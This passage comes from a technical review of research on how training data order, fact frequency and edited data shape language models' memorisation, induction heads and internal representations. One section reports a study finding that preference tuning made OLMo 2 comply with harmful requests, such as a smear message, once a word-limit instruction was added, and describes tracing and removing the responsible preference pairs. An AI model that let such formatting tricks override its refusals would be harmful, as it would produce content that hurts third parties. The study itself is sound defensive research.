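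The comparison between model sizes has a similar problem, because the peak learning rate of the 70-million-parameter model is about eight times that of the 12-billion-parameter model. If high learning rates do cause forgetting, the greater persistence in larger models may come partly from their lower rates.

### Why two studies of Pythia disagree

Biderman and colleagues had already concluded that data order has little influence on memorisation, though they had expected the model to memorise more of the texts it saw later in training. They used the same test as in the comparison with deduplicated models, prompting the 12-billion-parameter model with 32 tokens from each training sequence and checking whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised sequences in each group of 512 consecutive training sequences and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which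 describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. The counts fitted the distribution extremely well, both with and without deduplication.

The practical advice differs too. Biderman and colleagues say a developer can't reduce memorisation of a sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or end of training, but Lesci and colleagues recommend placing such texts early. They suspect that the disagreement comes from the measures and statistical methods.

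The measures differ in sensitivity. Exact reproduction of 32 tokens is all or nothing, while log-probability reflects small changes. Suppose training on a text raises its log-probability by 0.022 per token, as in the OLMo 2 experiment. Over 32 tokens this adds up to 0.7, which doubles the probability of the continuation. If that probability was one in a billion, it is now two in a billion, and the model still won't produce the text. Similarly, when Lesci and colleagues replaced log-probability with the share of tokens predicted correctly in their own data, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared.

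Exact reproduction also doesn't show whether the model would have produced a sequence without training on it. The model may correctly complete a licence notice or a list of consecutive numbers without having trained on that sequence, because similar texts occur throughout the corpus. The position of one copy in the training order then hardly matters. If many of the memorised sequences are of this kind, they would hide an effect of position on the rest.

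The good fit to a Poisson distribution is also weaker evidence than it seems. The ordinary 12-billion-parameter model memorised 1.62% of sequences, or about 8.3 in a group of 512. If the true rate rose steadily during the run from 5% below this average to 5% above it, the variance of the counts would be only 0.7% larger than with a constant rate. The plot that Biderman and colleagues used would look almost the same, because it compares the observed counts with a Poisson distribution but ignores when each count occurred. With the same trend, the second half of the run would contain about 59,000 more of the roughly 2.4 million memorised sequences than the first, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 1,500. Comparing the halves directly would therefore be a much stronger test of whether order matters than the shape of the distribution.

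| Study | Outcome | Compared with | Influence of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Exact reproduction of 32 tokens | A constant-rate Poisson distribution | None visible |
| Lesci and colleagues | Log-probability at each checkpoint | Held-out texts | Early texts gain most at first; the latest are best remembered at step 95,000 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Log-probability in finished and fine-tuned models | Random reorderings; an independent model | Later texts are more probable |
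| Banaei and colleagues | Log-probability during and after midtraining | Matched documents and a second run | Early effects fade; little influence at the end |

The OLMo 2 results show that a strong effect of position during training can almost disappear by the end. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the stage. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates lost at least 79% of their peak effect, yet at the final checkpoint the effect depended only weakly on when the model had seen a document. Early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate was higher, but they also lost more of it because more training followed.

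These studies support the claim that data order affects the probability a model assigns to its training texts, at least during training. The size of the difference at the end of training probably depends on the learning-rate schedule. It is still unclear whether order also affects verbatim reproduction in Pythia, because the published test could easily have missed a moderate trend.

### Fact frequency and linear representations

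The estimator also works for internal measures that a researcher can compute for one text at one checkpoint, such as the strength of a crosscoder feature on that text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the recorded data differently in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counting how often an OLMo model had seen each fact by a given checkpoint.

They studied 24 factual relations, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it has a representation s of Miles Davis at a middle layer and a representation o at the last layer, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation between them is nonlinear. For some relations, however, one linear map approximates it well for nearly every subject:

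o ≈ W s + b

W is the Jacobian averaged over eight examples. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each component of o for a small change in each component of s. The vector b is a constant offset. The method comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2024).

Merullo and colleagues tested a map by using it to edit the representation of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is the relation's "causality" score, which measures the effect of editing activations, not of training data.

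They measured a fact's frequency by counting the training sequences that contained both its subject and its object. Searching the actual batches, about 2 trillion tokens, for roughly 10,000 names and terms took about a day on 900 processors. Searching whole documents gives slightly higher counts, because training splits long documents and may separate the subject from the object. For GPT-J, an older EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters, the batches were not available, so they used counts from the whole Pile.

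Across eight OLMo checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Scores above 0.9 were typical once subject and object had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Relations that had passed the threshold by an early checkpoint already had high scores at that checkpoint.

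A model can answer factual questions correctly without a linear map of this kind. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84% of cases with five examples in the prompt, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole dataset.

These results don't show that frequency causes linear representations, because the shuffle randomises when a text appears, not how often a fact appears. Countries and their capitals appear together often because people write about them often, but they also differ from stars and constellations in other ways. Their names may be easier to tokenise, the texts may state the relation more plainly, and the same countries appear in many related facts. Any of these could make a linear map easier to learn. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions because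 pretraining models on altered data would cost too much.

The early checkpoints don't solve this problem. They show that no particular stage of training is required, but in shuffled data, a relation with 1,000 co-occurrences after 41 billion tokens will have about 49,000 after 2 trillion. The relations that pass the threshold early are therefore the most common ones, which also differ from rarer relations in other ways.

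Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict frequency from the linear maps. A regression fitted on OLMo-7B estimated how often an object's name occurs in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only the model's log-probabilities and accuracy. For co-occurrences, the improvement over simple guesses was small. Such predictions could be useful for models with undisclosed data, but their accuracy doesn't show that frequency is the cause, because a correlation is enough for good prediction.

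The shuffle creates some random variation that researchers could use. If a fact appears in 20 sequences over the whole run, an average of 10 will have come by the halfway checkpoint, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A researcher could compare facts that had appeared 13 times by then with equally common facts that had appeared only 7 times. This would require a score for each fact, such as whether the edit succeeds for that subject. But for a fact that appears 1,000 times in total, the standard deviation at the halfway point is only about 3% of the expected count. The comparison would therefore work best for rare facts, with counts far below the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues report.

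### Traces of recent training in activations

Activations can also carry information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) created a known order by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in six consecutive stages. They used questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures and assigned each figure to one stage. They also replaced each name with a random string so that the model could not use what it already knew about the person.

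After the last stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model about every string, using a question it had not seen in training, such as what the string means, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations for each stage and projected the six averages onto a line from the stage 6 average to the stage 1 average. The averages fell along the line in the order of training. The lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were nearly parallel, which suggests to the researchers that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

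A linear probe distinguished strings from the first and last training stages with about 90% accuracy, including strings held out from the probe's training. When the model had trained on all the data mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than chance. Simple statistics of the activations, such as their length, and measures of the model's confidence did not fully explain the probe's accuracy.

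To find out what the direction represents, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier stages. That stage's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the direction doesn't record when the model first saw a string. It also doesn't record only the latest exposure, because training three times as long on a stage moved its average further toward the same end. The averages were still in their original order after 30 more passes over all the data mixed together, although the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 63%.

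Because the researchers chose the order and the stages contained similar data, these experiments support the causal claim that training a model in separate stages on different sets of names leaves a linear trace of the order. The claim does not extend to pretraining, where a text usually appears once among millions of shuffled others and the learning rate changes over the run.

Another experiment suggests that the trace of a single text would be much weaker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in two training stages but used different questions about them in each. A probe was then only about 60% accurate at identifying the stage in which the model had seen a particular question, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

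Researchers could use Pythia to test whether a model encodes when it saw a name during pretraining. They could collect names that occur only once in the data, fit a probe to distinguish names seen early from names seen late, and test it on other names. Because the data is shuffled, early and late names are alike on average. A Pythia model trained on the same data in a different shuffled order could serve as a control, much as in the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues. A probe fitted to that model with the early and late labels from the first model's run should do no better than chance.

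### No comparison group for an induction head

This design compares texts the model has trained on with texts it has not, or texts it saw earlier with texts it saw later. Texts left out of training can stand in for Y_c(x; ∞). The design offers no similar comparison for a measure M_c of the whole model, such as an induction head's prefix-matching score. Every text passes through the same weights, so a checkpoint has only one such score, and there is no second score for the same checkpoint without the influence of a particular batch.

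Suppose a batch strengthens an induction head. This improves the prediction of repeated words in all texts, including the held-out ones. If the shared improvement is b and the effect specific to the trained texts is a, the estimator gives

(a + b) − b = a

The subtraction removes the trained batch's contribution to the induction head. In the invented example, the held-out texts improved by 0.05. Part of that improvement may come from better copying that the model learned from the trained batch, but the estimator subtracts all of it as background.

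Shared effects can be larger than specific ones. Banaei and colleagues compared their run with a second run that lacked the inserted documents, and found that the log-probability of arXiv papers they had never inserted was 0.042 per token higher in the run with insertions. Inserting a particular paper once added a further 0.023, which is the only part they could have measured from a single run. The 0.042 came from training on other papers, perhaps together with small differences in how the two runs were carried out.

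Looking for batches after which an induction head's score rises would not show whether code strengthens induction heads. The same shuffle that makes trained and held-out texts comparable also makes the mix of data nearly identical across long stretches of training. There are 1,024,000 sequences between two Pythia checkpoints. If 10% of all sequences were code and each landed independently, the share of code between checkpoints would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points. Variations that small are unlikely to change the head's score visibly, and the learning rate and the rest of the network are changing at the same time. Testing the effect of code requires a second run with a different amount of it, for example one resumed from the same checkpoint with altered data.

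## Resuming training from a checkpoint with altered data

To find out whether code strengthens induction heads, a researcher needs a second run with a different amount of code, which can start from a checkpoint of the first run. The researcher loads the weights and optimiser state from step k, alters the data that follow, and trains to a later step c. This second run, called a branch, shares its history up to step k with the original, so a difference at step c can only come from the altered data or from the way the researcher resumed training.

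### Pythia's pronoun swap

Biderman and colleagues used branches to test how the pronouns in training text affect gender bias. They resumed training the deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters when 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, remained. The text and its order were the same as in the original run, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. In a second branch of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the replacement covered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

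They measured bias with two benchmarks. In WinoBias, the model matches a pronoun to a person with a given occupation, and the score is the share of cases in which it prefers the stereotyped pronoun. The CrowS-Pairs score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence.

The WinoBias score fell in every branch, and the 6.9-billion model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. The CrowS-Pairs score also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased before the change. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a general test of word prediction, changed only slightly.

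Changing the last 7% of the data was therefore enough to move these scores. But both benchmarks measure answers, so they don't show what changed inside the models. If half the occupations in a test are stereotypically female, a model that always chose "she" would score 50%, even if it still linked nurses with women and mechanics with men as strongly as before. Always choosing "she" wouldn't explain a score below 50%. To check whether the associations changed, a researcher could fit one gender probe to the activations at the occupation words in the altered branch and another in an unaltered branch.

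Biderman and colleagues write that their setup isolates the effect of pronoun frequency, but the swap also weakens the link between names and pronouns by turning sentences like "John lost his keys" into "John lost her keys". The longer branch began at about step 113,000 and the shorter one at about step 133,000. By then the deduplicated models were on their second pass over the data, so they had already seen the same documents with the original pronouns. The branches also differ in learning rate, not only in the number of altered tokens. On Pythia's cosine schedule, the learning rate is about 19% of its peak when the longer branch begins and 11% when the shorter one does.

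### The unaltered branch as a control

Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing a partly retrained model with the baseline model. The released final checkpoint is the most convenient baseline but not an ideal control, because resuming a run can change the result even when the data stay the same. The optimiser state may be missing, or newer software may apply a different learning-rate schedule. Rounding differences between hardware can also change the result, as Tang and colleagues found when they repeated a Pythia run.

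The proper control is a second branch from the same checkpoint, on the same software and hardware, with unaltered data. The effect on an internal measure M is then

effect = M(altered branch at step c) − M(unaltered branch at step c)

The released checkpoint is still useful for checking the control. If the unaltered branch scores very differently from the released model at the same step, something went wrong when training resumed. Running two or three unaltered branches would show how much the measure varies through rounding alone. These repeats would have helped with CrowS-Pairs, whose scores moved up and down during training. Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models' bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable.

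Another control is to train a branch on data with an equally large but irrelevant change. Any change to millions of words disturbs training somewhat. In the pronoun experiment, a researcher could measure that disturbance by swapping another pair of equally common words.

Training an altered branch and its control over the last 7% of a run takes 14% of the compute of a full run, whereas comparing two complete recipes takes two full runs. The two branches also begin with the same heads, so the researcher doesn't have to match parts between models. But the result applies only to one model from one checkpoint onwards. A branch at step 133,000 can't show what the same alteration would have done at step 1,000, when most heads had not yet formed. A claim about the recipe in general would need branches from several seeds.

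### Ranking training texts by their influence on one head

Unlike the pronoun swap, which began with a hypothesis about the data, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) began with an attention head and searched for the training texts that had helped it form. It then altered those texts and trained again, which makes it the most detailed use of branches to explain a structure inside a model.

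They studied induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, in the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to capture these heads forming, so they retrained the models with the official settings and saved them more often. They measured induction heads by the prefix-matching score on 100 random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once. For each model, they chose one strong head and the window of training in which its score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the 14-million-parameter model, this was head 3 of layer 3, between steps 1,000 and 1,999.

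The ranking needs a measure of copying that has a useful gradient. They used the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token,

f = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ ⟨rₜ, u(yₜ)⟩

for M random sequences with repeats. Here rₜ is the head's output at position t, yₜ is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and u(yₜ) is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. If the head writes something into the model's activations that favours yₜ, the product is positive.

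An influence function estimates how f would change if one training text z counted slightly more. Suppose the loss on z gets a small extra weight ε. Near a minimum of the total loss, the weights then shift by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of f and dividing by ε gives the text's influence on the head:

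I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ ∇f

A positive value means that more weight on z would strengthen copying. Chen and colleagues take all derivatives with respect to only the head's own weights (the parameter subspace). These are the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it passes on.

Ĥ is an approximation because the exact Hessian is too large for most models. Even for one head of the 14-million-parameter model, the query and key matrices together have 64 × 128 = 8,192 weights, so their Hessian has about 67 million entries. The approximation, called EK-FAC, first treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. This reduces the Hessian to a product of two covariance matrices, one 128 × 128 and the other 64 × 64, with about 20,000 entries in total. EK-FAC then uses the gradients of individual texts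 to correct the scale along each direction. Chen and colleagues treat the query and key matrices as one block because the two jointly determine attention. They handle the value and output matrices separately and add up the three scores.

The formula's derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of its loss, and a model at step 1,000 of 143,000 is nowhere near one. The formula also leaves out influence through other parts of the network. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the formula assigns no influence to a text that helps only the previous-token head. The scores are therefore best seen as well-informed guesses about which texts matter, and Chen and colleagues say that influence scores do not imply causality.

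### Deleting and duplicating the top-ranked texts

To test the ranking, Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the top-ranked sequences. They deleted sequences by masking their gradients, so that these no longer contributed to the updates, and duplicated them by inserting an extra copy of each at a fixed step, such as step 900 in the 14-million model. The seeds, data order and settings otherwise followed the original Pythia runs, and the controls deleted or inserted the same number of random sequences. The duplication runs are identical up to the insertion, so they form true branches even when trained from step 0.

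They put the share of selected sequences at no more than 10%. It was 9.8% in most of the induction-head experiments, for example 100,000 of 1,024,000 sequences for the 14-million-parameter model, but 12.2% (100,000 of 819,200) in the duplication experiment on the 160-million-parameter model.

Deleting the selected sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Random deletion and insertion had little effect. These results held for both kinds of head at all four model sizes. In the 14-million-parameter model, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and most changed in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, so a researcher who followed only that head would have overestimated the effect on the model.

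Chen and colleagues give exact scores for a related experiment with synthetic text. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to extract about 900 patterns from the 14-million-parameter model's 2,000 most influential sequences. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs that generate new text with the same patterns. The researchers inserted this text into the training data of all four models and measured each model's induction score at the end of the window.

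| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 at step 900 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 at step 800 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 at step 700 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 at step 600 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains are similar in size, but the amounts of inserted data differ. In the 14-million-parameter model, 100,000 samples fill about 98 batches, so part of the gain could come from extra training of any kind. In the 160-million-parameter model, 10,000 samples fill only about ten batches. When Chen and colleagues used patterns from the 160-million-parameter model itself, its score rose only to 0.521. They don't explain why patterns from the smaller model worked better.

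The gains mostly reflect timing. Chen and colleagues found that scores with and without the changes eventually levelled off at similar heights, so a higher score at the end of the window means that the head was further along at that step, not that it would end up stronger. They followed the undisturbed 14-million-parameter model only to step 3,000, about 2% of a full Pythia run, so this finding covers only early training.

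Most of the influential texts contain a lot of internal repetition. Examples include XML files that list colour settings under the same tags, LaTeX, program code, tables of coordinates and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Influence is concentrated in relatively few texts and roughly follows a power law, with the top 10% of sequences accounting for up to half of the total. In the 14-million-parameter model, the highly ranked texts were largely the same for different induction heads, and interventions based on one head also affected the others.

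Chen and colleagues ran a stricter control, using text that matched the selected sequences in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and subject area. The selected sequences still had a stronger effect, which suggests that repeated word pairs are not all that matters. Ranking the texts by attention alone, leaving out what the head passes on, worked less well.

Influential texts were spread evenly over the training window, even though the head's score rose sharply within it. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from earlier or later in training, and the replacements worked about as well. They conclude that heads form through steady accumulation and that no special batch triggers them. As further evidence, they report that the score still rose when they masked 95% of all sequences.

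That last result is weaker than it seems. Adam scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a batch with fewer sequences still moves the weights by a similar amount. Pythia's batches are also unusually large for small models, so 5% of one is about 51 sequences, which may be enough to get the direction of the update roughly right. The number of updates may therefore matter more than the number of tokens, and masking sequences doesn't change the number of updates.

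Chen and colleagues also applied the ranking to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively, but they did not retrain these models because it would have required too much compute. The top-ranked texts included alphabetical word lists, monthly statistics and fragments of web pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models respond to more abstract repetition, but OLMo-2 was also trained on different data, which could explain why the examples differ. Without retraining, there is no evidence that these texts helped the heads form.

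### Whether induction heads cause in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of the same text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads play a major role in this ability in general, not just in literal copying. Much of the evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time in training. Chen and colleagues say their branches provide "direct causal evidence" for the link.

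They measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text with the score

ICL = (loss at token 500) − (average loss over the first 50 tokens)

A more negative ICL score means the model benefits more from a long context. Induction heads formed later and the ICL score got worse when the influential sequences were deleted, while duplicating the sequences made the heads form earlier and improved the score.

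This shows that the altered data changed both the heads and the ICL score, but not that the heads changed the score, because the data may have affected each by a separate route. Text full of repeated tags trains every part of the network that can exploit repetition, including the previous-token heads and the feed-forward layers. In statistical terms, the altered data is an instrument for the heads, and an instrument is valid only if it affects the outcome solely through the supposed cause. That assumption is doubtful here because the sequences that ranked highest by influence contained a lot of material to copy.

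They offer four pieces of evidence in support. Random deletions had little effect, so the ICL score doesn't respond to just any change in the data. Disabling the chosen head reduced the model's preference for the correct token in a synthetic copying task, and this reduction tracked the induction score during training. They also cite earlier work in which disabling induction heads impaired learning from examples in the prompt. Their insertions did not noticeably affect general language modelling or factual recall. None of these results rules out a separate route in the altered branches, and they acknowledge that "latent confounders remain a possibility".

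They could look for such a route by disabling the induction heads in both branches and comparing the ICL scores again. Suppose the score is −0.40 in the unaltered branch and −0.50 in the branch with duplicated sequences, a gap of 0.10. If the scores are −0.15 and −0.22 with the induction heads disabled, a gap of 0.07 remains, and most of the improvement came by another route. If the gap vanishes, the heads are a much more plausible cause. The test is imperfect because disabling a head also disturbs later layers that rely on it.

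Components other than induction heads also seem to matter for copying. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of eight small open models, disabling the strongest induction head in Pythia-70M reduced a synthetic copying score by 1.41, while disabling the feed-forward layer at the same depth reduced it by 2.16. Copying can also improve while induction heads become rarer. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.7 billion parameters with a separate component for copying. They repeated random sequences almost perfectly with only 4 induction heads at the shortest reported length, where ordinary models had 13 to 15. These models have a different architecture, so the result doesn't establish that the same happens in Pythia.

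Another difficulty is that the ICL score largely measures copying. Names and phrases from early in a Wikipedia article recur later, and a model that copies them has a lower loss at token 500. A link between induction heads and this score is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about other uses of context, such as inferring a task from a few examples.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the broader claim by removing much of the incentive to copy. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch with Pythia's settings, on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. For one model, they excluded a token from the loss if it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the sequence, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

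At step 5,000, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, with the same number of tokens masked at random, reached 93.5%, so the HAPAX model's lower accuracy came from which tokens were masked. The ordinary model developed 12 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while the HAPAX model developed only one.

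Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks with five examples each, such as naming a country's capital, where the model has to produce an answer rather than copy one. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. When they excluded cases where the correct answer happened to appear among the examples, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model's was 22.1%. Both models became able to do the tasks at about the same time.

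A score much like the one Chen and colleagues used improved suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse in the HAPAX model, even though the HAPAX model was at least as good at the tasks when copying couldn't help. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only at positions where copying doesn't help, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared.

The experiment's main comparison uses one seed, accuracy is low in both models, and HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them. Despite these limits, the experiment is strong evidence that these tasks don't require the usual sudden formation of induction heads. Şahin and colleagues also found that function-vector heads, which carry information about the task in the prompt, still developed and mattered.

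Chen and colleagues therefore draw a broader conclusion than their branches support. Repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads and improves prediction late in a long text. These results, together with the experiments that disable heads, make it likely that the heads account for some of the improvement, mainly through copying. The lay summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes the circuits as "directly responsible" for learning new tasks from examples, an ability that Chen and colleagues did not measure.

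### Repetition within a text and repeated documents

Repetition within a text helps induction heads form, but Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating whole documents during training can damage copying. In an XML file, the earlier occurrence of a tag is still in the model's context when the tag returns, so a head that attends to it reduces the loss. When a document returns thousands of steps later, the earlier copy is no longer in the context. The model can then predict the document better than a new one only if its weights have stored something about it, so training favours memorisation.

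The duplication experiments involved both kinds of repetition, because each inserted sequence was an extra copy of a text with repetition inside it. But with one extra copy, a text occurs only twice, not counting any other copies in the corpus. According to the formula fitted by Hernandez and colleagues, harm to a 70-million-parameter model begins at about 170 occurrences, so the benefit of the internal repetition could easily outweigh any harm.

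In the 14-million-parameter model, up to 50,000 synthetic samples worked better than the same number of natural ones, but at 100,000 the natural ones worked better. Chen and colleagues attribute this reversal to a lack of variety in the synthetic text, though they did not test this explanation. With about 900 patterns, 100,000 samples amount to roughly 110 per pattern, so the model may have started to memorise the patterns themselves.

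### Editing OLMo's preference data

Post-training stages are short enough to repeat in full. The Allen Institute publishes the checkpoint from before preference tuning along with the preference data, so a researcher can edit the data and rerun the stage from that checkpoint. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, written for the interpretability company Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

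They had noticed that preference tuning made the model comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, namely those that included an instruction about form. Both before and after preference tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request included "no more than 50 words", the model still refused every time before preference tuning but complied 95% of the time afterwards.

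The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. To find the pairs behind the new behaviour, Goodfire compared directions in the activations of the checkpoint before DPO:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards.
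2. For each request, they fed both responses to the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer. The mean of these 150 differences was their probe, so it is a single direction and not a trained classifier.
3. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations of the rejected response from those of the accepted one.
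4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Such pairs could arise because, when the dataset was built, GPT-4o graded several models' responses and the one with the best grade was accepted.

Goodfire then edited the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping their accepted and rejected labels reduced them by 78% but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. GPT-5-mini judged 100 responses to each of 120 requests from real conversations.

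Goodfire's baseline is a model retrained on the unmodified data, which is the proper control for a branch. As a second control, Goodfire removed the same number of pairs at random. The filtering result therefore supports the claim that these pairs caused much of the new behaviour. Swapping labels tests something slightly different, because a swapped pair actively trains the model to refuse. The result shows how well the behaviour can be corrected, but it overstates how much the original pairs contributed.

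Twenty language models had written the responses, and in another experiment Goodfire removed every pair that involved the four most suspicious models. This reduced harmful responses by 84%. But Goodfire ranked the models in several ways, and each ranking produced a different top four, so the experiment doesn't identify particular models as the source.

The ranking uses activations, but the measured outcome is again behaviour. Adding the probe direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations made it comply with harmful requests that had an instruction about form, but hardly changed its responses to requests without one. The direction can therefore produce the behaviour. This does not establish whether removing the pairs also prevents DPO from strengthening that direction. A researcher could test that by comparing the two retrained models' activations on the same prompts.

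The paper version, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), extends the analysis to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Compliance with harmful role-play requests rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% afterwards, and comparing responses with training pairs again revealed a cluster of harmful behaviour. Comparing the two checkpoints shows that the increase happened during DPO, but showing which pairs caused it would require the kind of retraining that Goodfire did with OLMo 2.

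In later work at Goodfire, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it. They used Dolci, the dataset behind Olmo 3's preference tuning, but trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. They decomposed the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a crosscoder for a single model, and grouped related features. They based their predictions on which groups were more active in accepted than in rejected responses, then compared these predictions with the model's responses before and after DPO.

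Predictions for the dataset as a whole explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, possibly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The observed changes are in features of the text that each model generated, so they show that the model wrote differently after DPO, but not whether it represents a given text differently.

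Bhalla and colleagues also altered the training data to give the model traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. They edited the responses to 5% of the prompts in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then tried to suppress the traits during DPO. Most suppression methods worked, but removing individual tokens was less effective for traits that spread over a whole response. These runs support causal claims about how the edited data affected Llama, but they don't show that Dolci has the same effects in Olmo 3, which began from a different base model.

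The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) presents Goodfire's work on Dolci as a study of Olmo and quotes Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, as saying that they measured effects against the official Olmo checkpoints. An official checkpoint is a weaker control than the retrained baseline in the OLMo 2 study, because it may differ from the altered run in software and hardware as well as in data.

It also matters whether altered data replace part of a stage or come after it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares the two in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using planted quirks such as a fondness for Italian food. In one version, examples of the quirk make up 1.2 to 2.4% of the preference data in the DPO stage. In the other, the model learns the quirk in extra training after DPO. The paper's main finding is that the way a model was trained strongly affects how easily interpretability methods detect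 its quirk. Only the first version is a branch in the sense used here, because extra training after DPO also adds updates that an unaltered run would not have had.

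## Training new models with one ingredient changed

Choices such as the data mixture or the batch size affect training from the first step to the last. To study their full effect, researchers train new models from random weights under recipes that differ in one ingredient. Branching from an existing checkpoint can't show how a choice affected structures that formed before that checkpoint.

Models retrained from scratch lack the shared training history that makes two branches of one run easy to compare. Their differences also include the full variation between seeds, so one run per recipe is weak evidence of the changed ingredient's effect.

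### Toxic text in the training data

Developers often filter hateful and insulting text out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues suspected in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that this filtering makes toxicity harder to suppress later. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for some features overlap, which researchers call superposition. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with that of an unrelated, more common feature. Pushing the activations away from toxicity would then disturb the other feature too.

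They measure this overlap as the entanglement of a feature i,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where vᵢ is the feature's direction as a vector of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is orthogonal to all others, and a value of 1 means that another feature lies on the same line. The formula uses absolute values because two opposite directions interfere with each other as much as two identical ones.

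Li and colleagues first tested the idea in a toy transformer with four layers and activations only four numbers wide. Three random processes, each following its own rules, generated the training sequences from the same four symbols. Each process contributed four features, so the model had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

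√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

They made one process rarer than the others and trained ten seeds at each level of rarity. As the rare process supplied more data, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

A more realistic test used OLMo-1B models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two seeds for each share, for a total of 12 models. The amount of C4 was the same for every model.

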